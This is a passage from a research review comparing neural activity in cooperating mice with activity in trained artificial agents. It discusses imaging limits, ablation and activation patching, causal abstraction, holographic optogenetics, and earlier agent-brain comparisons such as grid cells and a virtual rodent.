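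Calcium imaging also makes neural activity appear to last longer than it does. If a neuron's glow halves every half second, each frame retains about 95% of the previous frame's brightness, even if the neuron fired only once. A mouse that recomputes could therefore appear to latch. Estimating when the neurons fired would reduce this problem, as would blurring the agent's activity over time in the same way before comparing it with the mouse's.

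Slow measurements can also cause the opposite mistake. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* notes that if recurrent activity changes faster than a recording can resolve, its effects may be indistinguishable from those of a change in the input.

### When the partner reacts

Unlike a click or a flashing light, a partner responds to the animal being recorded. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that separating A from B can be difficult or impossible when the input is synchronised with the system's own activity. In the extreme case where u always equals h, the rules 0.2h + 0.8u and 0.9h + 0.1u make identical predictions, so no amount of data could distinguish them. Two partners may come closer to this case as they coordinate better.

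With agents, the researcher can break the feedback loop by replaying a recording of one partner, which can't react to the other. With two live mice, it may be better to treat the pair as one system. *Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation* (Eisen, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the Jacobian from recordings of a system with several parts. Some of the Jacobian's entries describe how each part affects itself, and others describe how it affects the other parts. In an artificial network with two areas, the method showed that the "sensory" area gained more control over the "cognitive" area during learning.

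For a pair of mice, the same entries would estimate how a small change in one brain alters activity in the other. But that influence has to pass through movement and the senses, which are slower and less direct than connections within a network. Eisen and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems, so it may not work as well on two calcium recordings.

No published study appears to have used fixed-point analysis, DSA or these extensions to compare cooperating animals with cooperating agents. Fixed-point analysis of the trained agents would need no new animal experiments, and it could show whether the agents latch or recompute before anyone looks for the same mechanism in mice.

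## How can a test show that matching representations do the same work?

Decoders and similarity scores can show that a mouse and an agent carry the same information, but testing whether either of them uses it requires an intervention. A researcher can set any unit in an agent to any value at any step, but the result can depend heavily on the value chosen.

### Switching activity off

A researcher can ablate a unit by setting its activity to zero, to its average, or to its value at another moment picked at random (resampled ablation). Suppose an agent is standing beside its poke square. One of its units has an activity of 5 when the partner is near and 9 when the partner is far away, and the agent pokes whenever the activity is below 7. The partner is far away three quarters of the time, so the unit's average activity is 8.

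| Replacement | Partner near | Partner far away |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pokes | Waits |
| Zero | Pokes | Pokes |
| Average | Waits | Waits |
| Random moment | Pokes a quarter of the time | Pokes a quarter of the time |

All three ablations remove the same information, but zeroing the unit makes the agent look unable to wait, while averaging its activity makes the agent look unable to poke. Jiang and colleagues set their agents' units to zero. Zero may have been an ordinary value for many of these units, because a ReLU unit can be at zero in normal operation. Repeating the test with average or resampled activity would show whether the choice of zero affected the result.

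A variable may be spread over many units that also have other functions. Researchers can then remove one or several directions of activity (a subspace), as Zhang, Phi and colleagues did with the dimensions their chasing agents shared with their partners. This leaves the rest of each unit's activity intact. The replacement value matters here too, because fully removing a direction sets the activity along it to zero, which may be far outside its normal range.

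### Copying "partner near" into the wrong moment

Ablation can show that an agent's cooperation depends on certain activity, but many kinds of damage would disrupt cooperation. Activation patching allows a more specific prediction. The researcher records activity in one episode, the source, and copies it into another, the target.

Suppose in the target episode the agent is one step from its poke square and its partner is six steps from the partner's own square, so the agent waits. In the source episode, the partner is one step from its square. The researcher copies the "partner near" activity from the source into the target. If the agent relies on this activity, it should now step onto its square and poke, although its partner is still far away and it will lose half a point for poking.

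Copying the whole hidden state would not show what it represents. The policy output depends only on the hidden state, so the agent would have the same action probabilities as in the source episode, whatever the copied activity represented. The researcher has to copy only the part that carries the partner's distance. Changing the layout between episodes can check whether that part also carries information about the agent's own route. If the agent's poke square was on its left in the source episode and is on its right in the target episode, the agent should step right. If it steps left, the copied activity also contained route information.

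The reverse patch, which copies "partner far away" into an episode where the partner is near, should make the agent wait. Copying from one "far away" episode into another should change nothing. Neither patch should have much effect on agents trained for separate rewards.

Copying the activity of individual units often won't isolate the partner's distance. For example, if s is the agent's distance from its square and p is the partner's distance from its own, unit 1 might have activity s + p and unit 2 might have activity 10 + s − p.

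| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Implied s | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 7 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Source | 4 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Target with unit 1 copied | 4 | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Target with only the partner's distance copied | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Copying unit 1 changes both distances and puts the agent at an impossible distance of −0.5 steps. The sum of the two units depends only on s, and their difference depends only on p, so keeping the target's sum and copying the source's difference gives exactly the state the network would have if both agents were one step away.

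An agent beside its square can poke in one step, so a patch lasting one step is enough to test the prediction about what the activity does. The same patch can also test how long the activity lasts. If the researcher hides the partner afterwards, a latching network should keep the copied state, while a recomputing network should soon lose it.

### Comparing an agent with an algorithm

A single successful patch could be a coincidence. Causal abstraction provides a systematic test by comparing a network with a simple algorithm under many interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose it as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and τ a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. For every permitted intervention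 i on the network, there must be a matching intervention ω(i) on the algorithm such that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

If researchers change the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, they must get the same answer as when they make the matching change to the algorithm and run that. This condition resembles topological conjugacy, but it concerns interventions rather than steps in time.

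The most common test is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had in another episode. In the network, this is called activation patching. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network does what the algorithm predicts. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a score of 1 for every variable means that all the interventions had the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

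An interchange intervention copies an internal variable from one episode into another, which can distinguish algorithms that normally produce the same behavior. Suppose one algorithm stores whether the partner is within three steps of its square, while another stores p − s, the partner's distance from its square minus the agent's, and pokes if the difference is 2 or less. When the agent is one step from its square, both algorithms always make the same choice. They should make different choices if the stored variable is copied from an episode with s = 5 and p = 6 into one with s = 1 and p = 6. The agent should wait if it uses the first algorithm, because the copied value is "far away", and poke if it uses the second, because the copied difference is 1. This test could show whether the agents use the difference that their "hold" units correlate with.

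To run the test, the researcher has to find where the network stores the variable. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns a rotation R that separates the variable from the rest of the activity. The patched state is

ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_target + D R h_source]

D selects the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable, and I − D selects the others. In the two-unit example, a 45° rotation would produce the required sum and difference, apart from a change of scale. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R until the patched network behaves as the algorithm predicts as often as possible. The researcher must choose how many coordinates the variable occupies, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number too.

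A variable can get a perfect score and still be made up of simpler ones. The 2023 paper that introduced the method found a perfect alignment for whether one word entails another, but that representation turned out to consist of representations of the two words. A "partner near" variable might likewise consist of the coordinates of the partner and its poke square.

Causal abstraction also defines what it means for activity to have the same causal role in a mouse and an agent, which is that both implement the same algorithm. No neuron has to correspond to a unit. However, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where each variable is represented. Researchers also need an alignment that assigns each variable its own part of the system. Without one, they wouldn't know which neurons to stimulate in a mouse.

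### States that the network never visits

Interventions can mislead if they put a network into a state that never occurs naturally, such as the distance of −0.5 steps in the example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions commonly produce such states. For example, if a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining one coordinate from a state on the edge with the other coordinate from a different edge state can produce a point 1.41r from the centre. The paper also reports unnatural states in practice with three popular methods, including a version of distributed alignment search.

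Some of these unnatural states are harmless because the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. Others can produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changes the answer to A, which seems to confirm that this direction represents the class. But for one of the inputs, the change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. An unnatural state can also appear harmless in one context and change behaviour in another.

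This objection applies to the ablations by Jiang and colleagues, who zeroed up to 40 of an agent's 256 units at once. Even if each of these units is often at zero, they may never all be at zero together when the agent is beside its square and its partner is far away. Removing random units had little effect, so the agents could tolerate some disturbance, but this doesn't show that removing the hold or proceed units produced states that occur in normal operation.

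The problem is easier to check in these agents than in most networks because their grid is small. The researcher can compare a patched state with the states the network reaches naturally at the same distances. Grant and colleagues build a similar comparison into the search for an alignment. They average natural states that have the intended values and penalise patched states for differing from that average. In a test with artificial data, this reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. They caution that the method reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating hidden pathways, and they recommend testing interventions in different contexts.

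### When the alignment does the work

A more fundamental objection is that the alignment itself may be too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment can be any reversible function, rather than just a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm for its task. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, some hidden state produces it. A flexible enough map can then, in effect, recover the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's answer, and convert it into a new hidden state that makes the network give that answer.

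Their experiments show that training can find such maps. In a task comparing two pairs of inputs, a flexible map reached over 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. In another task, language models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Flexible maps were almost perfect even for untrained models, and also aligned the algorithm with small models that never learned the task. An untrained agent in a cooperative task might be just as easy to align, since random connections preserve much of the information about its partner's position.

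Early philosophical accounts of computation had a similar problem, because they required only some mapping from a system's physical states to a program's states. According to Geiger and colleagues, many philosophers concluded from "triviality arguments" that they needed stricter criteria.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' language-model experiment, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. But this restriction assumes that networks encode the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the maps may have been performing part of the task themselves.

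Linear maps are better justified for Jiang and colleagues' agents because the policy output is a linear function of the hidden state, followed by a fixed conversion into probabilities. Any activity that affects the next action must therefore do so along particular linear directions. A variable encoded nonlinearly could still affect later actions through the recurrent connections, but a one-step patch wouldn't need to include it.

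Researchers can also respond by testing whether the alignment generalises. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some examples will work on others. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the names had not appeared in training, so the new examples have to be substantially different. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach these questions.

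These replies suggest a reasonably strict test for cooperating agents. The researcher would learn a linear alignment with some partners and grid layouts, then test it with others. The same search for an alignment should do much worse on untrained agents and on agents trained for separate rewards. Comparing several algorithms is better than testing one, because more than one can fit the same network.

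### What experimenters can do in animals

In animals, silencing one type of cell is more selective than silencing a whole region. Jiang and colleagues silenced ACC neurons in general and, separately, only the glutamatergic ones, and the mice cooperated less well in both cases. But most neurons in the cortex are glutamatergic, and silencing a cell type does not target the neurons that carry a particular representation.

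Patterned stimulation can show whether matching representations serve the same function. In two-photon holographic optogenetics, the experimenter first uses calcium imaging to record when each neuron is active. A spatial light modulator then shapes a laser beam into spots that land on chosen neurons, which carry a light-sensitive channel. A neuron responds only where the light is concentrated enough for the channel to absorb two photons almost simultaneously, so cells above and below the targets are largely unaffected.

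Two-photon optogenetic stimulation can change behaviour. The review *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application* describes an experiment on two groups of neurons in the amygdala, one associated with appetitive behaviour and the other with aversive behaviour. Stimulating one group suppressed the behaviour associated with the other. The animal's head was fixed in place, as it is in nearly all work of this kind. This would prevent a mouse from walking to its port or touching noses with its partner.

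*2P-FENDO-II* (Blot, Decombe and colleagues, 2026) describes a microscope that images and stimulates chosen neurons in freely moving mice through a flexible bundle of optical fibres. Its field of view is 480 micrometres wide, almost twice that of the first version, which could stimulate only about 10 neurons at once. Helium balloons support the bundle's weight, and the mice explored their cages about as much with the device as without it.

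The ACC would still be difficult to reach. Blot and colleagues used the microscope in the cerebellum, the visual cortex and the part of the cortex that processes whisker touch. They could record calcium signals to a depth of about 160 micrometres. Jiang and colleagues placed their ACC lens about ten times deeper. An implanted lens might reach that depth, but the experiment would also need two mice side by side, at least one attached to a fibre bundle.

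Stimulation can also activate neighbouring neurons by mistake. *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo* (Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that measures how each neuron responds to light aimed close to it, then aims the light to reduce this spillover. Timing matters too, because the "partner near" activity has to be produced while the partner is far away. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* (Zhang, Dzialecka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that bases its stimulation on the neural activity it is recording at that moment.

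Even with these tools, stimulation would only approximate a patch. Imposing the full "partner near" pattern would require activating the neurons that respond to a near partner and quieting those that respond to a distant one. No published experiment appears to have used patterned stimulation in cooperating mice.

### Do the published disruptions match?

The available evidence comes from cruder interventions, and what they did to behaviour can at least be compared.

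| Intervention | Correct trials | Misses | Total pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an agent's hold units | Fell sharply | Rose | Changed little |
| Removing an agent's proceed units | Fell sharply | Did not rise | Fell by 73% |
| Silencing the mouse ACC with a drug | Fell | No significant change | No significant change |

The ACC result matches neither of the others. If the ACC mainly kept a mouse from poking too early, silencing it should have increased misses, as removing hold units did. If it mainly triggered the poke, total pokes should have fallen.

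But the mouse result can't be taken quite literally. Suppose every poke is either one of the two in a correct trial or a miss. If C is the number of correct trials and M the number of misses, the total number of pokes is 2C + M. When C falls, M must rise, the total must fall, or both. Removing hold units mainly raised M, while removing proceed units mainly lowered the total. In the silenced mice, a loss of 20 correct trials would mean 40 fewer pokes, 40 more misses, or some combination. With hundreds of pokes in a session, changes of that size could easily go undetected in 18 pairs. How the researchers counted repeated pokes might also explain some of the discrepancy.

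Silencing the ACC may therefore have produced a mild mixture of the two effects seen in agents. If the ACC contains both hold-like and proceed-like neurons, the drug would affect both. The silenced mice also spent less time waiting, which fits a partial loss of the ability to hold. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence against a shared causal role, but a mixture of effects could explain almost any result, so it isn't good evidence for a shared role either.

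Weakening a random share of all the agent's units, including hold and proceed units, would be a closer counterpart to the drug. The test would be whether correct trials fall without a clear change in misses or total pokes. The random removals by Jiang and colleagues don't test this, because the researchers chose only from units whose activity was not significantly related to the task.

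## How well have such comparisons held up for agents acting alone?

Researchers have compared single artificial agents with animal brains for longer than they have compared cooperating pairs. Other groups have re-examined some of the results, most thoroughly the claim that networks trained to navigate develop a kind of cell found in rats' brains. This history provides some idea of how much weight to give a resemblance between an agent and a brain.

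### Mice and agents steering an object

The closest precedent for the study by Jiang and colleagues is *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues, 2022), which compared mice and artificial agents acting alone. The mice, whose heads were fixed in place, learned to move an object around a small arena with a joystick and earned a drop of water when it reached a zone in the centre. The agents learned the same task in simulation. Like the cooperating agents, they learned both a policy and an estimate of future reward.

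The researchers trained agents with 1,620 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and whether policy and value shared a network. They studied the design that performed the task best, rather than the one that most resembled a mouse brain. This was sensible, because choosing an agent for its resemblance to the brain would make that resemblance much less informative.

They defined the value of an object's position, s, by how soon the reward would arrive:

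V(s) = E[γ^(T − t)]

Here t is the present time, T is the time of the reward, E is the average over many attempts, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, a position two steps from the reward has a value of 0.81 and a position ten steps away has a value of 0.35. A neuron or unit counted as representing value if its activity across the arena correlated with V more than expected by chance.

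The researchers imaged thousands of neurons in six areas of the mouse cortex. Of the neurons tuned to the object's position, 22.9% met the criterion for value, but 17.9% would have done so by chance. The evidence for policy was clearer, as 17.4% of the neurons tuned to both position and movement matched the mouse's policy, compared with 5.6% expected by chance. Value and policy neurons tended to be most common in the posterior parietal cortex (PPC), which helps turn sensory information into action, though some differences between areas were not statistically significant. Both types also became more common there with training, as they did in the agents.

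Value was highest around the centre of the arena, so a neuron that responded only to the object being near the centre could be mistaken for a value neuron. To check this, the researchers made one half of the reward zone give ten times as much water as the other. In both mice and agents, more neurons or units became tuned to the richer side. In another test, the object moved at random regardless of how the joystick moved. Policy units almost disappeared from the agents and policy neurons became much rarer in the mice, while value representations were better preserved in both. These matching changes are stronger evidence than a match under one set of conditions, because position tuning alone doesn't predict them.

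Silencing the PPC reduced the mice's success rate to 77% of its usual level, while silencing either of two other areas had no significant effect. Silencing value or policy units also made the agents perform worse. But as in the cooperation study, the researchers silenced selected units in the agents and a whole region in the mice.

The researchers partly built in one of the reported similarities. Mice often steered the object through a favourite corner on the way to the centre, and many of their neurons were tuned to that area. The agents developed a similar concentration of tuning only when the researchers gave them a bonus for reaching such a waypoint. This suggests how neural activity might represent a valued waypoint, but it doesn't show that the agents and mice discovered waypoints in the same way.

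Suhaimi and colleagues ranked the cortical areas on nine properties found in the agents. The ranking shows which area was closest to the agents, but it doesn't quantify how closely the agents' activity matched the PPC. They caution that the similarities don't prove the brain uses the same algorithm, since learning to predict sensory input could produce some of the same activity.

### Grid cells in trained navigators

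Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, which is connected to the hippocampus. Each one fires whenever the animal is at any of many places that form a regular lattice of triangles across the floor. They are widely thought to support path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its movements. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a genetic change in mice that disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but spared other spatial cells.

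In 2018, Banino and colleagues reported in Nature that similar patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Several other groups reported similar findings. If an ordinary network develops such an unusual code just by learning to track its position, path integration probably explains why brains have it too.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to test how general the result was. They varied the architecture, the learning algorithm and the format in which the networks reported their position. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if just one unit scored highly for lattice symmetry.

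The output format made the biggest difference. Grids did not appear when networks output plain coordinates, or when each output unit responded most at one location and steadily less further away, which is roughly how place cells in the hippocampus behave. They did appear when a ring of suppression surrounded each output unit's peak.

A little mathematics shows why the ring matters. We can make a peak with a suppressed surround by subtracting a broad bump from a narrow one. In one dimension, leaving out constants, the strength of a repeating pattern with frequency k in this target is

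F(k) = aσ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − bσ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

where a and σ₁ are the height and width of the narrow bump, and b and σ₂ are those of the broad one. If a = 1, σ₁ = 1, b = 0.5 and σ₂ = 2, F is zero at k = 0 and greatest at about k = 0.96, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats every 6.5 units of distance. Without the broad bump, F is greatest at k = 0, so the target favours no repeating pattern. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. By choosing this target, a researcher therefore encourages a repeating pattern and sets its spacing before the network learns anything.

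Even with the ring, modest changes to the width of the peaks could remove the grids. In one search of 1,086 training runs with variants of the target, only one run did better than the standard version, and two repeats of it from different random starting points failed. Real place cells respond over areas of different sizes, and many respond at several locations. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the outputs these features, the networks still tracked their position well but formed no grids. When grids did form, they had only one spacing at a time, whereas an animal has several groups of grid cells, called modules, each with its own spacing.

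The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) explains that if researchers hadn't already known about grid cells, their models would have been very unlikely to produce them.

### The reply, and where the dispute stands

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), who were behind some of the criticised models, replied within weeks in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that the new results fitted their existing theory, because grids appeared in the cases it predicted and not in others. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) set out that theory in detail in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. Targets with a suppressed surround favour waves of a particular spacing, and units that can't have negative activity tend to combine three such waves at 60° to one another,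 which produces a triangular lattice.

The same article defended trained grid-cell models but not the best-known example, the 2018 network of Banino and colleagues. It found that the network's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. The network's activity also usually froze when the simulated animal walked past the place where a wall had been during training, whereas real grid cells keep firing in an informative way.

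Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory describes the consequences of the chosen targets, not of path integration. The same targets can produce grids in networks that receive no information about movement. Sorscher and colleagues had also released a model that formed square lattices without a suppressed surround. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices depended on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With much less dropout, the lattices vanished but the network tracked its position just as well.

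Both sides thus agree that the choice of target matters a great deal, and disagree mainly about what that means. In their review, Dorrell and Whittington take a middle position, which seems reasonable. They don't consider sensitivity to settings a fatal objection, since the brain could use the right settings, and are more concerned that nobody has observed place cells with the required suppressed surround. They also argue that path integration aligns the lattices. Without it, models of this kind produce lattices in two orientations 30° apart, whereas the grid cells in a real module all line up. On their account, grid cells reflect the combined need to track movement, encode position precisely, and respect biological limits such as non-negative firing. The original claim was therefore too simple, though path integration is probably part of the answer.

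Grid-like units in a network may also function differently from grid cells in the brain. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, removed different units from a trained network to see which ones it needed for path integration. The network relied on units whose activity formed bands across the arena, not on the units that looked most like grid cells. In mice, however, disrupting grid cells impairs path integration.

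High prediction scores did not reveal any of this. An earlier study had reported that networks of this type explained activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that the networks might score well because their activity varied in many independent directions, which gives a regression more signals to combine. Across the architectures they tested, those with more varied activity did have higher published scores. They called this finding preliminary, but two other groups then found a similar relationship for vision in monkeys and hearing in humans.

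Models that theorists built by hand have a better record. In continuous attractor models, the connections between neurons sustain a pattern of activity that shifts as the animal moves. Because the connections stay the same, the models predict that two grid cells that fire in neighbouring places in one room will keep that relationship in another room, and even during sleep. They also predict that the population's activity will have the shape of a doughnut, since moving far enough in either of two directions returns it to its starting state. Experiments later confirmed both predictions, which are better evidence for the models than the lattice, since the lattice was built in.

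### A simulated rat

Brains control bodies, which most artificial agents lack. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) gave their network a realistic simulated rat body with 38 controllable joints. They filmed real rats moving freely and trained the network to make the simulated body copy them. At each step, the network received the body's current state and the real rat's movements over the next fraction of a second, and computed the forces needed to follow them, which is called inverse dynamics.

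This design let the researchers match animal and agent moment by moment. They recorded neurons in the rats' motor cortex and in the sensorimotor part of the striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. For each neuron, they tried to predict its spikes from the network's activity or from measured features of the rat's movement, such as joint angles, speeds and forces. The network's activity predicted most neurons better than the best of these features did, even though the features came from the real rat and the network was controlling a slightly imperfect copy. The network's activity also had a more brain-like geometry than the features did when the researchers compared behaviours such as walking, rearing and grooming.

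Aldarondo and colleagues did several tests that make it less likely that their inverse dynamics network predicted neurons best simply because a large network gives the regression more to work with, as may have happened with grid cells. They trained two other kinds of network on data from the simulated rat, one to predict the result of an action and the other to forecast upcoming states. Neither predicted the neurons as well as the inverse dynamics network. They also retrained the original network with bodies of the wrong weight, or with a head that was too heavy or too light. These changes often made it worse both at copying rats and at predicting their neurons, but only occasionally reduced the similarity in geometry. Since the network's size stayed the same, size alone can't explain why its predictions got worse.

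Every architecture the team tried gave broadly similar results, and the better a network copied the rats, the more closely it tended to match their brains. With grid cells, by contrast, networks could do the task very well and look nothing like the entorhinal cortex.

The finding also held after a correction to the data. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) reported in *Author Correction* that a software bug had wrongly excluded many neurons. Fixing it raised the number of recorded cells from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. The reanalysis gave the same results with similar effect sizes.

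The researchers acknowledge that some combination of movement features should predict the neurons just as well, because the network computes its activity from the rat's movements and the state of the body. They also didn't alter the rats' neural activity, so we don't know whether the recorded neurons do the job that the network's units do. There is good evidence that inverse dynamics describes activity in these regions better than the alternatives they tested, but a better alternative may exist.

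### An algorithm that predicted differences between neurons

The last case compares a brain with a learning rule rather than with the activity of a trained network. In standard reinforcement learning, the estimated value V changes after each reward r in proportion to the prediction error, r − V. If several neurons learn this way, they should all settle on the average reward. Distributional reinforcement learning, which computer scientists developed to improve artificial agents, instead lets the neurons learn at different rates from rewards that are larger or smaller than expected.

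Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 with probability p and to nothing otherwise. A neuron that learns at rate α⁺ when the outcome is better than expected, and at rate α⁻ when it is worse, settles around

V = α⁺p / (α⁺p + α⁻(1 − p))

If p is 0.5 and the two rates are equal, V is 0.5. An optimistic neuron, which learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones, settles at 0.75, and a pessimistic neuron, with the opposite ratio, settles at 0.25. If the cue always led to a reward of exactly 0.5, all three would settle at 0.5. The spread between neurons therefore distinguishes a gamble from a certain reward with the same average, which a single estimate can't do.

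This leads to predictions that the standard theory doesn't make. Neurons should differ consistently in how much reward they predict and in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. Those that respond more to good surprises should predict more reward. In 2020, Dabney and colleagues reported this pattern in mouse dopamine neurons, which signal prediction errors.

In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in macaques. In the first of two existing datasets, two monkeys chose between pictures that signalled different chances of a reward. The researchers found 41 neurons in the ACC that encoded prediction errors. A neuron's optimism in one half of the trials correlated with its optimism in the other half at 0.44, so the differences between neurons were not just noise. Optimism also carried over to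 a second set of pictures. As predicted, neurons that responded relatively more to good surprises were more optimistic, with a correlation of 0.41.

Muller and colleagues then tested a previously untested prediction, that individual neurons would learn at different speeds from good and bad surprises. The first dataset couldn't show this because the monkeys already knew the pictures' values. In the second, with two other monkeys, the values kept changing. The researchers fitted four models to the ACC neurons and scored them on data left out of the fitting. The model that allowed unequal learning and unequal responses did best, and the standard model did worst.

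The evidence has some gaps. The researchers found no reliable sign of the pattern in two other prefrontal areas, perhaps because few neurons there encoded prediction errors. The first dataset was also unsuitable for a more direct test, which would be to read the whole distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity. Normalisation, in which neurons scale their responses relative to other activity, could also explain part of the result. It can curve a neuron's response to reward so that it looks optimistic or pessimistic. Muller and colleagues see normalisation as a possible mechanism for distributional learning rather than an alternative to it. But if it could produce the curved responses without the unequal learning, optimism alone would be weak evidence, and the results on learning speed would matter more.

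### Why some cases are stronger

The four cases differ in what the researchers knew beforehand, which alternatives they tested, and whether the result depended on details of the model.

| Case | Predicted in advance? | Tested against alternatives? | Robust to changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an object (Suhaimi and colleagues) | Partly: representations changed in similar ways under new conditions | Compared six brain areas, but used one main learning algorithm | Better-performing designs had more value and policy units |
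| Grid cells (Banino and colleagues) | No: grid cells were already known | Later comparisons with smoothed noise undermined it | No: grids depended on the output format and other settings |
| Virtual rodent (Aldarondo and colleagues) | Partly: tested a specific idea about what motor regions compute | Beat movement features and two other types of network | Yes, across network designs |
| Distributional learning (Muller and colleagues) | Yes | Beat the standard learning model | Appeared in mice and macaques, but not in every area tested |

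Advance prediction matters because researchers who know what they are looking for can keep adjusting a model until they find it. Suppose a design that has nothing in common with the brain has a 5% chance of producing a convincing resemblance. If a team tries 20 such designs independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A published resemblance then means little unless we know how many designs failed. The recordings can be older than the prediction. Muller and colleagues used old data, but the theory had already specified which pattern to look for.

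Comparing a model with alternatives matters because almost any model of a task might predict neural activity well. The virtual rodent is convincing mainly because it predicted the activity of the same neurons better than plausible competing models did.

The comparison in the cooperation study by Jiang and colleagues has weaker support than those for the virtual rodent or distributional learning. The researchers did not test their non-cooperative agents against the mouse neurons as a rival model. They also published the mouse and agent findings together, so neither set was used to test predictions from the other. The agents behind the main results all had the same architecture, so we don't know whether the partner signal would also appear in agents with a different one.

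Because the output format mattered so much for grid cells, the cooperating agents' input format is a design choice that particularly needs checking. Agents that saw their partner from their own point of view, rather than as coordinates on a map, might cooperate just as well without developing the same "hold" units.

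## Which differences between animals and artificial agents limit the comparison?

A difference between mice and artificial agents limits the comparison only if it undermines a claim that they share behaviour, decodable information, geometry, dynamics or causal role. Modellers can remove some differences by building agents differently. Others come from how little of a mouse's brain experimenters can record.

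| Difference | Claims most at risk | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agents receive their partner's coordinates | Behaviour, dynamics | Restrict what agents can see |
| Agents start from nothing and practise far longer | Behaviour, geometry | Compare at equal skill; train agents on other tasks first |
| A microscope captures few of a mouse's neurons | Dynamics | Hide most of the agent's units too; disturb the mouse's neurons |
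| Agents lack separate excitatory and inhibitory cells | Causal role | Fix the sign of each unit's connections |

### Coordinates instead of eyes and noses

Mice must look, smell and touch to locate their partners, whereas Jiang and colleagues gave their agents coordinates. The agents therefore have no counterpart to approaching and interacting, two of the three behaviours that mice used to prepare for a joint poke.

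A modeller could hide the partner unless the agent uses a step to look. Under the existing rewards, looking would lose 0.1 points, like any other step, while a badly timed poke loses 0.5. If the partner is ready with probability q, looking first avoids an average loss of 0.5 × (1 − q) points from mistimed pokes, so, ignoring the delay, it is worthwhile whenever q is below 0.8. The agent would have to remember what it saw, which would make its dynamics more comparable with a mouse's.

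Agents with a restricted view can still behave differently from mice. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with simulated agents in a maze where a robot "predator" chased them. The mice sought water, and the robot puffed air at them if it caught them. The agents could detect the predator only when it was in their field of view. Mice paused near the start in about 28% of runs, apparently to check for danger, but the standard agents never did in 1,000 runs.

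### Practice and prior experience

The cooperating agents had far more practice than the mice. Each of the agents' training phases lasted 16 million steps, while the mice trained together for 30 sessions, or 15 hours in total, after 6 to 12 sessions alone. If the grid's eight rows spanned the mice's 30-centimetre chamber, each row would be 3.75 centimetres long. With steps of a quarter of a second, an agent would move at an easy 15 centimetres a second, and one phase would take 46 days without a break, about 74 times as long as the mice trained together. The amounts of practice would be equal only if each step lasted 3.4 milliseconds, and a mouse would have to run at 11 metres a second to match that pace.

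The agents needed this much practice even though they received an extra reward for exploring situations they could not yet predict. But they started with random connections, whereas the mice had evolved to deal with other mice and lived in pairs before and throughout training. A mouse may therefore have represented its partner's position before it saw the task. If so, the mouse and the agent could end up with the same information, but only the agent would have acquired it by learning to cooperate.

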